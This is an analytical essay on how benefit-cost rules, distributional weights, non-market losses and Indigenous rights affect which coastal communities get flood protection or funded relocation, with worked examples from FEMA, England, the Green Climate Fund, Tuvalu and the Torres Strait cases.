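The pass mark has hardly changed in recent years, but the calculation behind it has changed twice. In November 2023 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revised Circular A-94, its guidance on benefit-cost analysis for federal programmes. FEMA then cut its discount rate from 7% to 3.1%, according to *FEMA Streamlines Benefit-Cost Analysis in Hazard Mitigation Grant Programs*, a notice from the Association of State Floodplain Managers. FEMA also introduced distributional weights, which raised the value assigned to buildings in neighbourhoods with household incomes below the national median.

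On 8 April 2025, OMB's director revoked the new circular and reinstated the 1992 version (Vought (2025), *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*), and FEMA went back to a 7% discount rate. ASFPM's *FEMA Rolls Back BCA Rates for Mitigation Projects* explains that any project FEMA had not yet awarded by that date had to use the higher rate, including phased projects and those that needed a second review for more money.

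Consider a $10 million project that prevents the same amount of damage every year for 50 years. A dollar a year for 50 years has a present value of

(1 − 1.031^−50) / 0.031 = $25.25 at 3.1%, and (1 − 1.07^−50) / 0.07 = $13.80 at 7%.

If the project prevents $594,000 of damage a year, its benefits are worth $15 million at a 3.1% discount rate, for a benefit-cost ratio of 1.5. At 7%, they are worth $8.2 million and the ratio is 0.82. The change in rate alone makes a project that passed comfortably ineligible. To pass at 7%, it would have needed a ratio of at least 1.83 at 3.1%.

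A higher discount rate lowers the benefit-cost ratio of projects against sea-level rise even more, because their largest benefits come late. If yearly benefits grow by 2% a year, a benefit-cost ratio of 1.5 at a 3.1% discount rate falls to 0.72 at 7%.

FEMA's test compares each project with doing nothing, so the higher rate makes both a wall and a buyout less likely to pass. A village could fail the test for both and get neither.

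It is harder to establish whether the weights are still in use. FEMA and OMB had developed them together from 2022. FEMA (2025) announced in June that it was working to bring "all aspects" of its analysis into line with the reinstated guidance. That probably ended the weights, but neither the announcement nor FEMA's benefit-cost page mentions them. Anyone building a tool for American grants can check whether the weights are gone by entering the same building in the current calculator twice, once in a poor neighbourhood and once in a rich one, and seeing whether the results match.

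The discount rate still appears to be 7%. The consultancy Tidal Basin (2026) was giving applicants that figure in April 2026. A search for the latest official rate can easily turn up a different one. *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2026) lists inflation-adjusted rates from 1.1% to 2.0%, but according to its covering memo, these are for leasing decisions and "cost-effectiveness" analysis, not benefit-cost analysis of public investment. FEMA also calls a project "cost-effective" when its benefit-cost ratio reaches 1.0, so a language model that matched the two phrases could discount the $10 million project at 2.0% and report a ratio of 1.87, more than double the correct figure. A named official should approve the rate, and the tool should store it as a fixed setting, with its source and date, rather than look it up.

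### Who gets a buyout offer

An American buyout also needs a willing local government, which normally pays a quarter of the cost. In the game that *Equity Implications of Federal-Local Cost-Sharing in Flood Buyouts* models, the federal government first sets its share of the cost and a maximum subsidy, $250,000 in the main version. Each local government decides whether to take part and what to offer. Each household then picks the year k in which to move, so as to minimise

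(M − S) / (1 + r)^k + the sum over the years before k of D_t / (1 + r)^t.

M is the cost of moving, S the subsidy, D_t the expected flood damage in year t, and r the household's own discount rate. The paper sets r at 18% for low-income households, which have trouble borrowing, and at 12% for high-income ones. By this formula, a household should move once a year's expected damage exceeds (M − S) × r / (1 + r). If moving costs $100,000 after the subsidy, a high-income household moves when it expects about $10,700 of damage a year and a low-income household at about $15,300, so the same offer leads fewer low-income households to move.

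Local governments widen the gap in two ways. They lose property tax when homes disappear, so they have a reason to offer less or to choose homes with the tax roll in mind. A government that can't afford its quarter of the cost, or the staff to run a programme, doesn't take part, so its residents never receive an offer.

In a simulation of 34,493 invented households in nine flood-prone regions, a 75% federal share led 4.0% of high-income households to move but only 1.1% of low-income ones. Raising the low-income rate from about 28% to 70% of the high-income rate required a federal share of at least 85%, and federal spending rose from $82 million to $375 million.

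The paper's more attractive proposal is to vary the federal share with local income. This brought the poorer group's rate to 78% of the richer group's for $420 million. The paper calls that 25% cheaper than paying 90% everywhere, which cost $648 million. It is actually 35% cheaper, but the flat 90% share also produced a more equal result (87%). Judging by the results at 85% and 90%, a flat share that reached 78% would cost about $500 million, so the saving for the same result is probably closer to a sixth.

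These numbers depend heavily on the assumed discount rates. Reaching the 70% mark takes a federal share of 78% if the rates are 14% and 12% instead of 18% and 12%, and 92% if they are 25% and 8%. The model came within 16% of the overall share of households that moved in four real programmes. That is a decent match, but it doesn't test the gap between rich and poor, which is the paper's main finding.

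The third mechanism, non-participation, matters most for an AI tool, and it doesn't depend on any assumption about how families discount the future. A tool that ranks applications has no data on places whose governments never applied, so its output may look fair across applicants while the poorest places are missing. FEMA's 2026 notice raises the federal share to 90% for small impoverished communities, but only those with no more than 3,000 people and average incomes at or below 80% of the national figure. In the simulation, New Orleans needed a share of at least 85% for meaningful participation, but it is far too big to qualify for the higher share.

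### How an international fund chooses

The board of the Green Climate Fund, the largest international climate fund, judges proposals by six criteria it adopted in 2014: expected impact, potential to change practice beyond the project, wider development benefits, the needs of the recipient, the country's ownership of the project, and efficiency and effectiveness. The fund has no single ratio or pass mark, and a poor, exposed country can make a strong case on need even if its property is worth little. The fund also aims to spend at least half of its adaptation money in particularly vulnerable countries, including the least developed countries, small island states and African states.

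Like England's minimum for deprived areas, that target protects a group but not any particular member. The fund doesn't choose between villages either. Proposals reach the board through approved organisations, with a no-objection letter from the national government, and by then somebody has already drawn the project's boundary. The six criteria also leave more to judgement than a formula does. If a language model scores proposals on all six, somebody has to decide how to weigh need against efficiency. Otherwise the scores will reflect a weighting that nobody chose and that may vary between proposals.

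### The case for ranking by value for money

A limited budget will leave some people unprotected, but ranking schemes by value for money at least keeps the total harm down. Four schemes like the £8 million example, at £7.5 million of grant each, use £30 million and produce £40 million of net benefits. The same £30 million spent on schemes that score 0.4 would produce £12 million. The £28 million difference is mostly flood damage to other people's homes. Those people also have a claim on the money, but they are easier to overlook because nobody has told them that they lost a flood wall.

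A published rule also limits favouritism. In England, councils complained during the consultation that they were at a disadvantage to the Environment Agency, which both manages the programme and proposes its own projects. Defra replied that the Agency must apply the same rules whoever the sponsor is. Outsiders can partly check this, because a council with the figures for two schemes can quickly recompute both scores.

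FEMA's points offer less protection of this kind. Officials may select projects out of order for reasons that include geographical spread and "alignment with administration, agency and program priorities". An applicant can appeal a denial within 60 days, but only by identifying a technical or procedural error. Residents can't apply themselves, and the notice gives them no legal rights as beneficiaries.

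England's funding formula openly favours places that can contribute funding, so a tool that applied it perfectly would favour them too. Because this preference is in a public document, a council can argue against it, and Defra has committed to reviewing the policy after three years. Regional flood and coastal committees, which must consent to the Environment Agency's yearly programme, can also raise a levy from local authorities and spend it outside the ranking on local priorities, including a village that scores too low for a grant.

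## Finding what the cost-benefit objective leaves out

A committee that spends its levy on a low-scoring village presumably thinks the score omits or undervalues something. Anyone who wants to build that into a tool first needs to know why the score didn't reflect it. The calculation includes a poor family's house, but at a price that reflects the family's poverty. It leaves out the care that neighbours provide for each other's children, although an economist could try to estimate what that care is worth. A better estimate won't help if residents say that no sum of money could make up for losing their burial ground.

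### Losses that count for too little

Cost-benefit analysis adds up dollars regardless of who gains or loses them. The usual justification is the Kaldor–Hicks test, under which a project is worthwhile if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The test doesn't require the winners to pay, and Liscow and Sunstein argue in *Efficiency vs. Welfare in Benefit–Cost Analysis* that in practice they never do. FEMA, for example, has no authority to make a town it has protected compensate anyone.

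Without that compensation, it matters who gains and who loses, because a dollar is worth more to a poor household than to a rich one. Distributional weights correct for this by multiplying each household's gains and losses by

(average income / household income)^η.

The power η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises. If income rises by 1%, the value of an extra dollar falls by about η%. At η = 0, every weight is 1, as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. At η = 1.4, a household on half the average income has a weight of 2^1.4, or 2.64, so $10,000 of flood damage to its home counts as $26,400. A household on twice the average income has a weight of 0.38.

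Liscow and Sunstein give an example in which FEMA has $10 million for one levee. The levee could save either 50 homes worth $210,000 each, in a community where households earn $150,000 a year, or 100 homes worth $90,000 each, in one where they earn $50,000. The unweighted benefits are $10.5 million and $9 million, so the richer community gets the levee. If benefits are weighted relative to a median income of $75,000, with η = 1, the weights are 0.5 for the richer community and 1.5 for the poorer one. The weighted benefits are $5.25 million and $13.5 million, so the poorer community gets the levee. Any η above about 0.14 reverses the ranking, so its exact value hardly matters here.

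A simpler fix is to value every home at the same average price. In this example that is $130,000, which makes the benefits $6.5 million and $13 million. American agencies already do something similar for deaths, using a single figure of about $12 million for each expected death prevented, whoever is at risk. A tool shouldn't also apply income weights to a uniform figure like this, because that would correct for income twice.

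*Socioeconomic distributional impacts of evaluating flood mitigation activities using equity-weighted benefit-cost analysis* examined buyouts and building retrofits in New York City. Unweighted benefit-cost ratios were higher in richer neighbourhoods, and income weights could shift investment towards poorer ones. Stronger weighting (a higher η) increased the benefits to disadvantaged areas but lowered the total economic return.

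Whether weights help a poor village depends on who bears the loss. In the European model's dike example, a kilometre of coast needed about 94 residents to justify a dike if they earned $40,000 each, and about 378 if they earned $10,000. Suppose $40,000 is the national average, taxpayers on average incomes pay for the dike, and the poorer residents would themselves bear the $60,000 cost of moving.

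| Weighting rule | Weight at $10,000 income | Residents per km needed for a dike |
|---|---|---|
| η = 0 (no weights) | 1 | 378 |
| η = 1 | 4 | 94 |
| η = 1.4 | 6.96 | 54 |
| η = 2 | 16 | 24 |
| η = 1.2 or more, with weights capped at 5 | 5 | 76 |

At η = 1, the weight cancels the difference in income. Above 1, the poorer village has a lower population threshold than the richer one. But if the government pays the full $60,000, the cost falls on taxpayers, so the residents' weight no longer applies and the threshold returns to 378. Weights therefore protect a poor village from uncompensated removal but do little to prevent a fully funded buyout. A tool that multiplies every dollar spent in a poor district by the same weight will not account for this difference.

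Weights also don't change how much a household receives for a buyout, because FEMA pays the home's market value from before the disaster. Rachel Young (2026), in *Does government-assisted relocation help households*, reports an average payment of $40,583 in neighbourhoods with a large Black population and $93,977 in those with a large white population. Approval for a buyout raised the share of people who moved within five years by about 18 percentage points where under 20% of residents were Black, but by 6 points in majority-Black neighbourhoods. Lower payments are a plausible reason, since they buy less elsewhere, but the data can't separate their effect from that of other differences between the neighbourhoods.

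### The dispute over weights

The most obvious objection is that nobody knows η precisely. Economists infer it from how much insurance people buy, how they spread spending over their lives and how much happier they say they are when they earn more. *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective* (Acland, 2025) puts the plausible range at 1.2 to 2.0, which gives a household on a quarter of the average income a weight between 5.3 and 16. Acland limits weights to between 0.2 and 5, partly so that benefits to the very poor don't outweigh everything else, and admits that these limits are arbitrary. Every value of η in the plausible range gives the village above a weight over 5, so the limit reduces it to 5 whichever value is used.

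Part of the disagreement is political. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, notes that distributional weights are supposed to reflect both how much income affects different people's wellbeing and how much society values improving that wellbeing. Research can narrow estimates of the income effect, but how much society values the improvement is a political judgement that a software team has no particular standing to make.

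Many economists would rather governments choose the projects with the highest net benefits and help the poor through taxes and transfers, because cash wastes less. In the levee example, the poorer community's levee costs $10 million and saves homes worth $9 million. The government could instead give each of the 100 households $100,000, which is $10,000 more than the value of the home it would lose.

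Liscow and Sunstein reply that the cash is rarely paid. An agency can't spend its flood budget on income support, and legislatures seldom compensate the people who lose from a particular decision. Both worked on the American guidance that introduced weights in 2023, so they are defending their own policy. They also report that every former president of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis opposed some of the proposed changes, including those on equity.

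Hemel (2025) argues that an analysis should count both the costs and the benefits of redistribution or neither. A tool that gives extra weight to helping poor households, but ignores any economic cost of raising and redirecting the money, counts only the benefits.

The case for using weights to rank adaptation projects seems stronger the less available the cash alternative is. Leaving weights out is also a choice, because it sets η at zero, well below the range Acland gives. But there is enough disagreement that a tool should show the ranking at η = 0 and at two or three higher values, and mark the places whose result changes.

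Weighting also needs good income data. Suppose a district has two households, one with half the average income and one with one and a half times the average. A tool using district figures would see an average income and assign a weight of 1. At η = 1.4, the households' own weights are 2.64 and 0.57, which average 1.60. Acland also warns of the opposite error. Measuring income before taxes and benefits makes poor households look poorer than they are, which inflates their weights.

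### Losses nobody has measured

Weights can adjust only losses that already have a price. *Improving economic assessment and decision-making for managed retreat through CBA+* (Cross, Doberstein and Lueck, 2025) reviewed 128 studies and reports on retreat, cost-benefit analysis and its alternatives. Only 14 presented an economic assessment of retreat. All of these dealt with flooding, and all were hypothetical cases or demonstrations of a method. The review found no account of the assessments governments had used in real retreat programmes, but its search was targeted rather than systematic, so it may have missed some.

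Such assessments commonly undervalue or omit many things, including health, attachment to place, social ties, Indigenous values, restored ecosystems, the work of planning and consultation, and the effects on the places where people resettle. Most of the 14 studies named some of these but left them out of their calculations. McGee argues in *A Place Worth Protecting* that FEMA's method has the same gap because it mainly measures physical risk to property and neglects long-term social costs.

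Many of these are non-economic losses, meaning losses of things that people don't trade in markets. Economists have several ways of putting a figure on them:

- **Replacement cost.** The analyst prices the nearest substitute. This suits food that people catch or grow themselves, but it leaves out whatever the substitute lacks, such as the fishing trips on which children learn from their grandparents.
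- **Traces in markets.** House prices can show what buyers pay for a beach or a quiet street. They say little about families who would never sell.
- **Health records.** One of the 14 studies used the rise in prescriptions of psychiatric drugs after floods as a stand-in for distress. This misses anyone who suffers without seeing a doctor.
- **Surveys.** Researchers ask people what they would pay or accept, or compare how much a move lowers their life satisfaction with how much extra income raises it.

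Even a crude estimate can matter. Suppose a household of four catches and gathers 500 kilograms of food a year, which would cost $8 a kilogram in a shop. Replacing it would cost $4,000 a year, or about $133,000 in present value at a 3% discount rate if the loss is permanent. This adds $33,000 per person to the $60,000 used in the model for moving someone with an income of $10,000, and lowers the threshold for a dike from 378 residents per kilometre to 243.

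Where no credible estimate exists, the analyst can calculate how large the missing value would have to be to change the decision. In the earlier example of 80 people with incomes of $40,000, the dike cost about $43,000 more per resident than retreat. If the harm to each resident from lost friendships, distress and lost attachment to the place is valued at more than that, the dike has the lower total cost. Officials may find it easier to judge whether the harm exceeds $43,000 than to estimate its exact value.

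Counting omitted benefits can also favour retreat. Young estimated a benefit-cost ratio of 0.84 for American buyouts in the preferred scenario, which counts benefits only from the additional people who left mapped flood zones under the programme. The estimate leaves out better health, less flooding for neighbours and restored wetlands. If these benefits were worth a total of 16 cents per dollar of cost, the programme would break even.

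### What people would pay and what they would accept

Researchers can use surveys to measure a home's value to a resident in two ways. Willingness to pay is the most the resident would give up to stay, and willingness to accept is the least the resident would take to leave. The two amounts can be very far apart for a home, though they should be close for something like a bag of rice.

People may demand more to give up a home than they would pay to keep it, partly because they can't pay more than they have. A retired fisherman with $5,000 in savings can't offer $100,000 to keep his house, but he can turn down $100,000 for it. The endowment effect adds to the gap, because people tend to demand more for something they own than they would pay to acquire it. If the thing has no close substitute, even a large sum may not make up for losing it.

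Suppose each of the 80 residents would pay at most $15,000 to stay, but would want at least $80,000 on top of moving costs to leave. The extra cost of the dike, $43,000 per resident, lies between the two figures, so an optimiser will choose retreat if it uses willingness to pay and the dike if it uses willingness to accept.

The choice between willingness to pay and willingness to accept depends on whether staying is treated as something residents have to buy or something they already have. Willingness to accept is surely the more natural starting point for people who live in a place and would have to give it up. Yet Liscow and Sunstein note that the 1992 American guidance, which is now back in force, refers only to willingness to pay.

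Willingness to accept is hard to measure because residents who expect their answers to set the compensation have a reason to overstate the amount they would need. Records of voluntary buyouts offer a partial check, since they show how many owners accepted a given price, although some of those owners may have felt they had no other choice.

### What happens to people who move

The best evidence on mental health comes from Christchurch, New Zealand. After the 2011 earthquake there, the government decided that rebuilding on some of the city's land was too costly or too dangerous, and moved about 8,000 households. It offered to buy the land and houses at their official pre-earthquake value. Owners could refuse, but the government said it would cut off water, sewerage and electricity to those who stayed.

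*Heterogenous Mental Health Impacts of a Forced Relocation* (Hoang, Noy and Le Van, 2025) used health records to compare 7,821 of the people who had to move with 108,132 residents of other damaged parts of the city. Those who had to move had 22% higher odds of receiving medication for a mental health problem. If 10 in 100 people would have received a prescription anyway, that increase would bring the number to about 12. The study found no increase in severe cases that needed hospital or specialist care.

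The harm fell mostly on older people. Residents over 65 had about two and a half times the odds of receiving medication, and the effect lasted at least until the end of 2018. The effect was not statistically significant in any of the younger age groups. A tool that applied one average figure per person would understate the harm in a village of pensioners and overstate it in a suburb of young families.

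Most of these people stayed in the same city, kept their jobs and, if they owned their homes, received compensation. Renters received nothing from the scheme. The harm could well be greater where a move also takes people away from their work and relatives.

Staying can be harmful too. Koslov, Merdjanoff and colleagues (2021), in *When rebuilding no longer means recovery*, surveyed people in the United States who had either rebuilt or taken a voluntary buyout after Hurricane Sandy. Those who rebuilt reported more stress than those who took buyouts, though some of the gap may reflect differences that existed before people made their choice. The review *Health and wellbeing implications of adaptation to flood risk* finds ample evidence that relocation harms health, but also cases where well-supported moves helped. When a small village in Fiji relocated with its residents involved in the decisions,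 children gained better access to school and the quality of life improved.

Adding wellbeing to the objective won't always favour protection. The effect seems to depend on the residents' ages, the support they receive and whether they had a real choice, so a tool needs to record all three before estimating it.

### Effects on neighbours, schools and languages

People nearby also gain or lose when a community moves. *Managed Retreat and Flood Recovery* studied a New York State programme after Hurricane Sandy and found that buyouts raised the value of nearby property, improved local business and attracted buyers with higher incomes. These benefits go to the owners who remain, not to the people who left. Rising prices could also push out renters nearby.

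The receiving town may need more school places, clinics and water supply. Whether the analysis counts these depends on where the analyst draws its boundary. Cross and colleagues explain that a village that loses residents loses their taxes, but in a national analysis this loss cancels out because the same people pay taxes elsewhere. Building new classrooms is still a net cost to the country if the old school had spare desks and the new one is full.

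Some losses come in steps, which makes them hard for an optimiser to represent. Suppose a village school has 24 pupils and closes if it has fewer than 20. It stays open after four children leave, but closes when a fifth does, and the other 19 lose their school. A model that adds up a fixed loss per household can't show this. Standard cost-benefit theory also assumes that changes are small enough to leave the surrounding system intact.

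A language spoken in a single village is a more serious case. If its 200 speakers move together, they may keep using it at home and in the shop, but if they accept separate offers and scatter across a city, their children will probably grow up speaking something else. The buyouts could cost the same and prevent the same damage, so the tool has to record where people go and with whom. *Social consequences of planned relocation in response to sea level rise* makes the related point that much heritage consists of stories and customs, which a move can disrupt even if every building survives.

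### Losses that money may not make good

Everything so far assumes that some payment or substitute could leave people as well off as before. Cost-benefit analysis depends on this assumption, because the Kaldor–Hicks test treats any loss as offset by a gain of equal value. Cross and colleagues report that many Indigenous values don't allow such substitution. Of the 14 assessments they found, only one tried to take an Indigenous community's particular perspective, and that community had few possible new sites.

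Philosophers call two values incommensurable when no common unit measures both. Applied to a burial ground, the claim is that no sum of money, however large, measures its value. A descendant who refuses $1 million for the graves, and then $10 million, may be refusing any sale rather than bargaining for a higher price. She may believe that she owes the dead her care, that the graves are not hers to sell, and that taking any amount of money for them would be a betrayal.

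When a survey asks for a monetary value, residents who object to pricing graves refuse to answer, write zero in protest or name an absurd sum. Analysts commonly drop these responses as unusable, so the estimate comes from residents who tend to care less about the graves.

Adding up what each family would accept to leave also doesn't measure the value of a people's continued existence as a community, because that doesn't belong to any one member. Each of 50 families might accept an offer that is good for that family, given that the others are leaving anyway, and all 50 might still regret that the community has gone.

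The standard reply is that every budget implicitly puts a price on these things. A ministry that declines to spend $24 million to keep a burial ground dry has shown that it values the burial ground at less than $24 million. If it does spend the money, it can't spend it on something else, and at the American figure of $12 million per expected death prevented, the same sum could prevent two deaths. On this view, refusing to discuss the price only ensures that nobody checks whether the choices are consistent.

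The reply is right that protecting the burial ground has a cost and that other people bear it, but it doesn't show that money can make up for the loss. The ministry's refusal is evidence of what the ministry was willing to spend, which may have little to do with what the graves mean to the descendants. One can also accept that a budget can't save everything and still deny that a payment settles the matter, just as a hospital that can't treat every patient doesn't conclude that it has compensated the ones it turns away.

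According to Cross and colleagues, some researchers would put a figure on Indigenous values so that decision-makers don't ignore them, while others would leave them out of the calculation because the figure misrepresents them. Leaving them out is only safe if a constraint protects them, because an optimiser counts a value with neither a price nor a constraint as zero. If protecting the graves is a constraint, the tool can report the net benefit given up to meet it without claiming that this is what the graves are worth.

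### Scoring instead of pricing

Multi-criteria analysis seems to avoid the problem because nobody has to put a dollar value on a community. Officials and residents list what matters to them, score each option on each criterion, agree how much each criterion should count, and add up the weighted scores. Three of the 14 retreat assessments used this method, and Cross and colleagues think it can reveal losses that would otherwise go unmentioned.

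But the scores can be as arbitrary as any price. For the village of 80 people, a buyout costs $19.2 million and a dike $22.7 million. Suppose cost counts for 60% and keeping the community together for 40%, and each criterion is scored by a common method that gives the best option 100 and the worst 0. The right-hand column shows the effect of adding a $60 million sea wall to the options.

| Option | Total with two options | Total with three options |
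|---|---|---|
| Buyout, $19.2m | 60 | 60 |
| Dike, $22.7m | 40 | 95 |
| Sea wall, $60m | – | 40 |

Adding the sea wall changes the winner from the buyout to the dike, even though the sea wall itself cannot win. It widens the cost scale, so the $3.5 million difference between the buyout and the dike shrinks from 100 points to about 9. The weight on community stays at 40%, but the implied value of keeping the village together rises from $2.3 million to $27.2 million. Anyone who wanted a particular result could therefore get it by choosing which options that cannot win to include.

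Fixing the scales before anyone proposes options would prevent this trick, but people would then have to say how many dollars a given change in the community score is worth, which they were trying to avoid. Multi-criteria analysis also takes a lot of residents' time, and Cross and colleagues warn that influential groups can manipulate it. Lawrence and colleagues left money out of a 2019 analysis entirely to focus on neglected values, but this led them to implicitly assume that protection works perfectly, which biased the comparison against retreat.

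The method is most useful for finding out what residents care about. Its total score shouldn't determine whether a village survives, because in any such total a large enough saving can outweigh the loss of the community.

### A test for each omission

For each thing the objective leaves out, the builder of a tool can ask the people who would lose it whether any payment or substitute could make up for the loss. If they say no, and still say no after hearing what protection would cost others, the builder should take it out of the trade-off and consider protecting it with a constraint. If they say yes, the builder should check whether it already has a price. If the price is low only because the owners are poor, the builder should give it a weight. If there is no price, the builder should measure the loss and then perhaps weight it too.

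| Omission | Likely treatment | What the tool needs |
|---|---|---|
| Full value of a poor household's property | Reweight | Household income and a record of who bears the loss |
| Food that people catch or grow | Measure, then reweight | Quantities and local shop prices |
| Mental health | Measure | Ages, support offered, whether the move is voluntary |
| Ties between neighbours | Measure | A survey, or the value at which the decision changes |
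| Costs to the receiving town | Measure | Spare capacity in schools, clinics and water supply |
| A village school | Measure as a step | The number of pupils at which it closes |
| A language with one home | Usually take out | Whether its speakers can and will move together |
| Burial grounds | Ask; take out if no substitute is acceptable | The descendants' answer |
| A people's existence as a community | Take out | A collective decision, not a sum of individual ones |

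These are starting points, and residents may disagree with them. Some communities have moved their dead and would do so again, so for them the cost of reburial belongs in the budget like any other.

The builder must also avoid counting the same loss twice. If residents have said how much money they would accept to leave their homes, that amount probably already covers the loss of their neighbours and fishing, and the distress of moving. Adding separate estimates for these would overstate the case for staying and give a sceptical finance ministry a good reason to reject the whole analysis.

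## Setting limits from sovereignty, rights and cultural loss

Even if residents accepted a price for every loss, the funder might still not have the authority to decide which communities to protect. A ministry may lack that authority when it ranks a village with its own government or a country's last habitable island. The arguments for this vary in strength, and most support a narrower claim than a right to a sea wall.

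### Self-determination

Self-determination is the right of a people to choose its political status and run its own affairs. Both of the UN's main human rights treaties begin with it. It presumably covers whether a people stays on its land, so a funder can use a score to inform that decision but not to make it.

The right also covers the choice to leave. In October 2025 the remains of Typhoon Halong destroyed 90% of the infrastructure of Kipnuk, a Yup'ik village in Alaska that has since voted to move. Its tribal administrator, Rayna Paul, told a US Senate committee that "as a sovereign tribal nation, we have the right to determine our future". The Makah Indian Tribe (2026) and twelve other tribes quote her in a brief to the US Supreme Court. Paul wanted a new site, so a tool built on the assumption that Indigenous communities always prefer protection would have been wrong about Kipnuk.

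The sovereignty argument is strongest against a funder that would move a village to save money. It is weaker as a claim on the budget, because a government's right to decide that its people will stay doesn't necessarily entitle it to other people's money. Still, that right is worth little to a village that can't afford either to stay or to move. In the United States, the federal government has a "trust responsibility", a legal duty to look after tribes' interests, which gives a tribe a better claim on federal money than most applicants have.

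Hemsby has no such government. Its residents vote for the parliament whose ministers write the funding rule, and if they lose the village, they can move to Norwich and still live among people who share their language and customs. A tribe whose language and ceremonies belong to one place has nowhere comparable to go. Many tribes also governed themselves before the state that now ranks them existed, and the land they still hold is often what that state left them. The Shoalwater Bay Indian Tribe, on the coast of Washington State, has 355 acres, a small fraction of its original territory.

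These seem good reasons to give peoples a power of refusal that ordinary villages don't have. But they don't justify treating the loss of a home in Hemsby as less real, and residents there need some other kind of protection.

### Free, prior and informed consent

The standard of free, prior and informed consent requires Indigenous peoples' agreement, given without pressure and with full information, before a decision about their land is made. Its main source is the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. Article 10 rules out relocation without this consent and requires prior agreement on fair compensation, with the option of return where possible.

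Each word has a practical meaning for someone building a tool:

- **Free.** Nobody may threaten the community to get its agreement. The Christchurch offer, which came with a warning that water and power would stop, would fail this test.
- **Prior.** The community has to hear about the choice while it is still open. If a ministry consults a village after a national ranking has already fixed the budget, it is only announcing a result.
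- **Informed.** Residents need to see the alternatives and the assumptions behind them. In the European model, halving the assumed cost of moving a person doubles the number of residents needed to justify a dike, so a village can't judge the result without knowing that number.

The declaration isn't a binding treaty. The binding treaty, the International Labour Organization's Convention 169, is weaker and has only about two dozen parties. It also calls for consent to relocation, but a government can relocate people without their consent after a legal procedure such as a public inquiry. The Green Climate Fund and the World Bank have stricter policies, which require consent before they finance a project that would relocate Indigenous people.

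The standard has a large gap because it applies only to actions. A fund that declines to build a wall has not relocated anyone, even though rising water later forces residents to leave. An agency that wants to avoid a difficult negotiation can therefore comply by doing nothing, which leaves the village with neither a wall nor a funded move.

### When the place is a country

Tuvalu has about 11,000 people on nine low islands. Better data might correct the worldwide model's recommendation to do nothing on nearly all of Tuvalu's coast, but the model would still assess each floodplain separately. Losing the last habitable island would therefore count for no more than losing the first, and the total would not include the loss of the country itself.

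International lawyers have traditionally required a state to have territory and a population. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's highest court, issued an advisory opinion on climate change. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025), the Court held that an established state doesn't necessarily stop being a state when it loses one of its constituent elements.

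This sentence may mean less than small islands hoped. Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, describes two readings. The Court may only have restated the usual view that states don't easily lose their status, even if their government collapses for a time. Or it may have accepted that a state can continue with no land or resident population, which would be a profound change. The judges gave no reasoning, which a post on Columbia Law School's climate law blog criticizes, so the text doesn't show which reading is right. One judge, Peter Tomka, wrote separately that the disappearance of a state's land would tend to end its legal existence, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *The ICJ's Historic Nod to Self-Determination and Climate Change Impacts*.

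Under the Falepili Union treaty, in force since August 2024, Australia recognises that Tuvalu's statehood and sovereignty will continue despite sea-level rise. Australia also admits up to 280 Tuvaluans a year to live, work and study, and they can travel back and forth. In return, Tuvalu, which had few other offers, gave up some of its sovereignty. It must get Australia's agreement before making security arrangements with any other country.

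About 8,750 people, counting family members, registered for the first ballot in 2025. Registering cost little and committed them to nothing, so the turnout doesn't show that they want to abandon the islands. Two years earlier, Tuvalu had amended its constitution to declare that the state will exist forever, even without land. Many people probably want both the option to leave and a country to return to.

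Legal continuity can lead a funder to underestimate the loss of a country's land. If Tuvalu would keep its UN seat and its fishing waters, which provide much of its government's revenue, an analyst could argue that losing the islands costs less than it seemed to. But the legal status that the ICJ protected doesn't replace a place to live, and a government without territory can't run a school in its own language for children in Brisbane.

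Statehood also doesn't mean that 11,000 Tuvaluans deserve more money per head than 11,000 people on an exposed coast in Bangladesh, but it does support treating the country as one unit and guaranteeing that some of it stays habitable for as long as engineers can manage it. Tuvalu's government should then choose which islands to defend. In England, a minimum for a whole group gave little to any single village, but in Tuvalu the minimum is needed to protect the group's survival.

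### Two rulings on the Torres Strait

The Torres Strait Islands lie between Australia and Papua New Guinea, and many are barely above sea level. Islanders have brought two cases against Australia, winning one and losing the other.

In 2019, eight islanders complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors one of the two main human rights treaties. In *Billy v Australia*, decided in July 2022, the committee found that Australia had been too slow with adaptation measures such as sea walls, and that the delay had violated the islanders' rights to home and family life and to enjoy their culture as a minority (UN Human Rights Committee, 2023).

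The committee found no violation of the right to life because, as the case commentary *Daniel Billy and Others v Australia (Torres Strait Islanders Petition)* explains, it thought Australia still had time to keep the islanders alive, including by relocating them. But relocation can satisfy people's right to life and still violate their right to their culture. An optimiser that treats a seawall and a relocation as equivalent ways to keep people safe therefore leaves out a distinction the committee made.

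According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Daniel Billy and others v Australia (Torres Strait Islanders Petition)*, the committee asked Australia to compensate the islanders, consult them properly and secure their safe existence on their own islands. Australian courts cannot enforce the committee's decisions. In its reply, the Australian Government (2023) acknowledged "deeply meaningful impacts on culture and ritual".

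In the second case, Pabai Pabai and Paul Kabai, elders from the islands of Boigu and Saibai, sued the Australian government for negligence in the Federal Court of Australia. They argued mainly that its emissions targets were too weak, and alternatively that it had mishandled the funding of sea walls. In *Pabai v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2025), Justice Michael Wigney accepted much of their evidence. He found that climate change was ravaging the islands, that the islanders had collectively lost part of their traditional way of life, known as Ailan Kastom, and that the government had paid scant regard to the science when it set three of its four targets.

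He still ruled against them, for several reasons. Courts don't impose a duty of care on high-level government policy, because judges have no proper standard for deciding whether it is reasonable. Even if there had been a duty, the extra warming from Australia's weak targets was too small to count as a material cause of the harm. Australian negligence law also doesn't compensate for loss of culture. The claim about sea walls failed for much the same reasons. According to *Pabai Pabai v Commonwealth of Australia*, a summary by the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the government had also provided all the funding requested, and on the evidence, the shortfall was due to cost overruns and the regional council's administration.

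| | *Billy* (2022) | *Pabai* (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | UN committee of experts | Australian judge |
| Law applied | Human rights treaty | Negligence |
| Slow or inadequate sea walls | Part of the violation | No duty of care over funding |
| Loss of culture | A violation of rights | Real, but no damages |
| Legal force | Not enforceable in Australia | Binding, under appeal |

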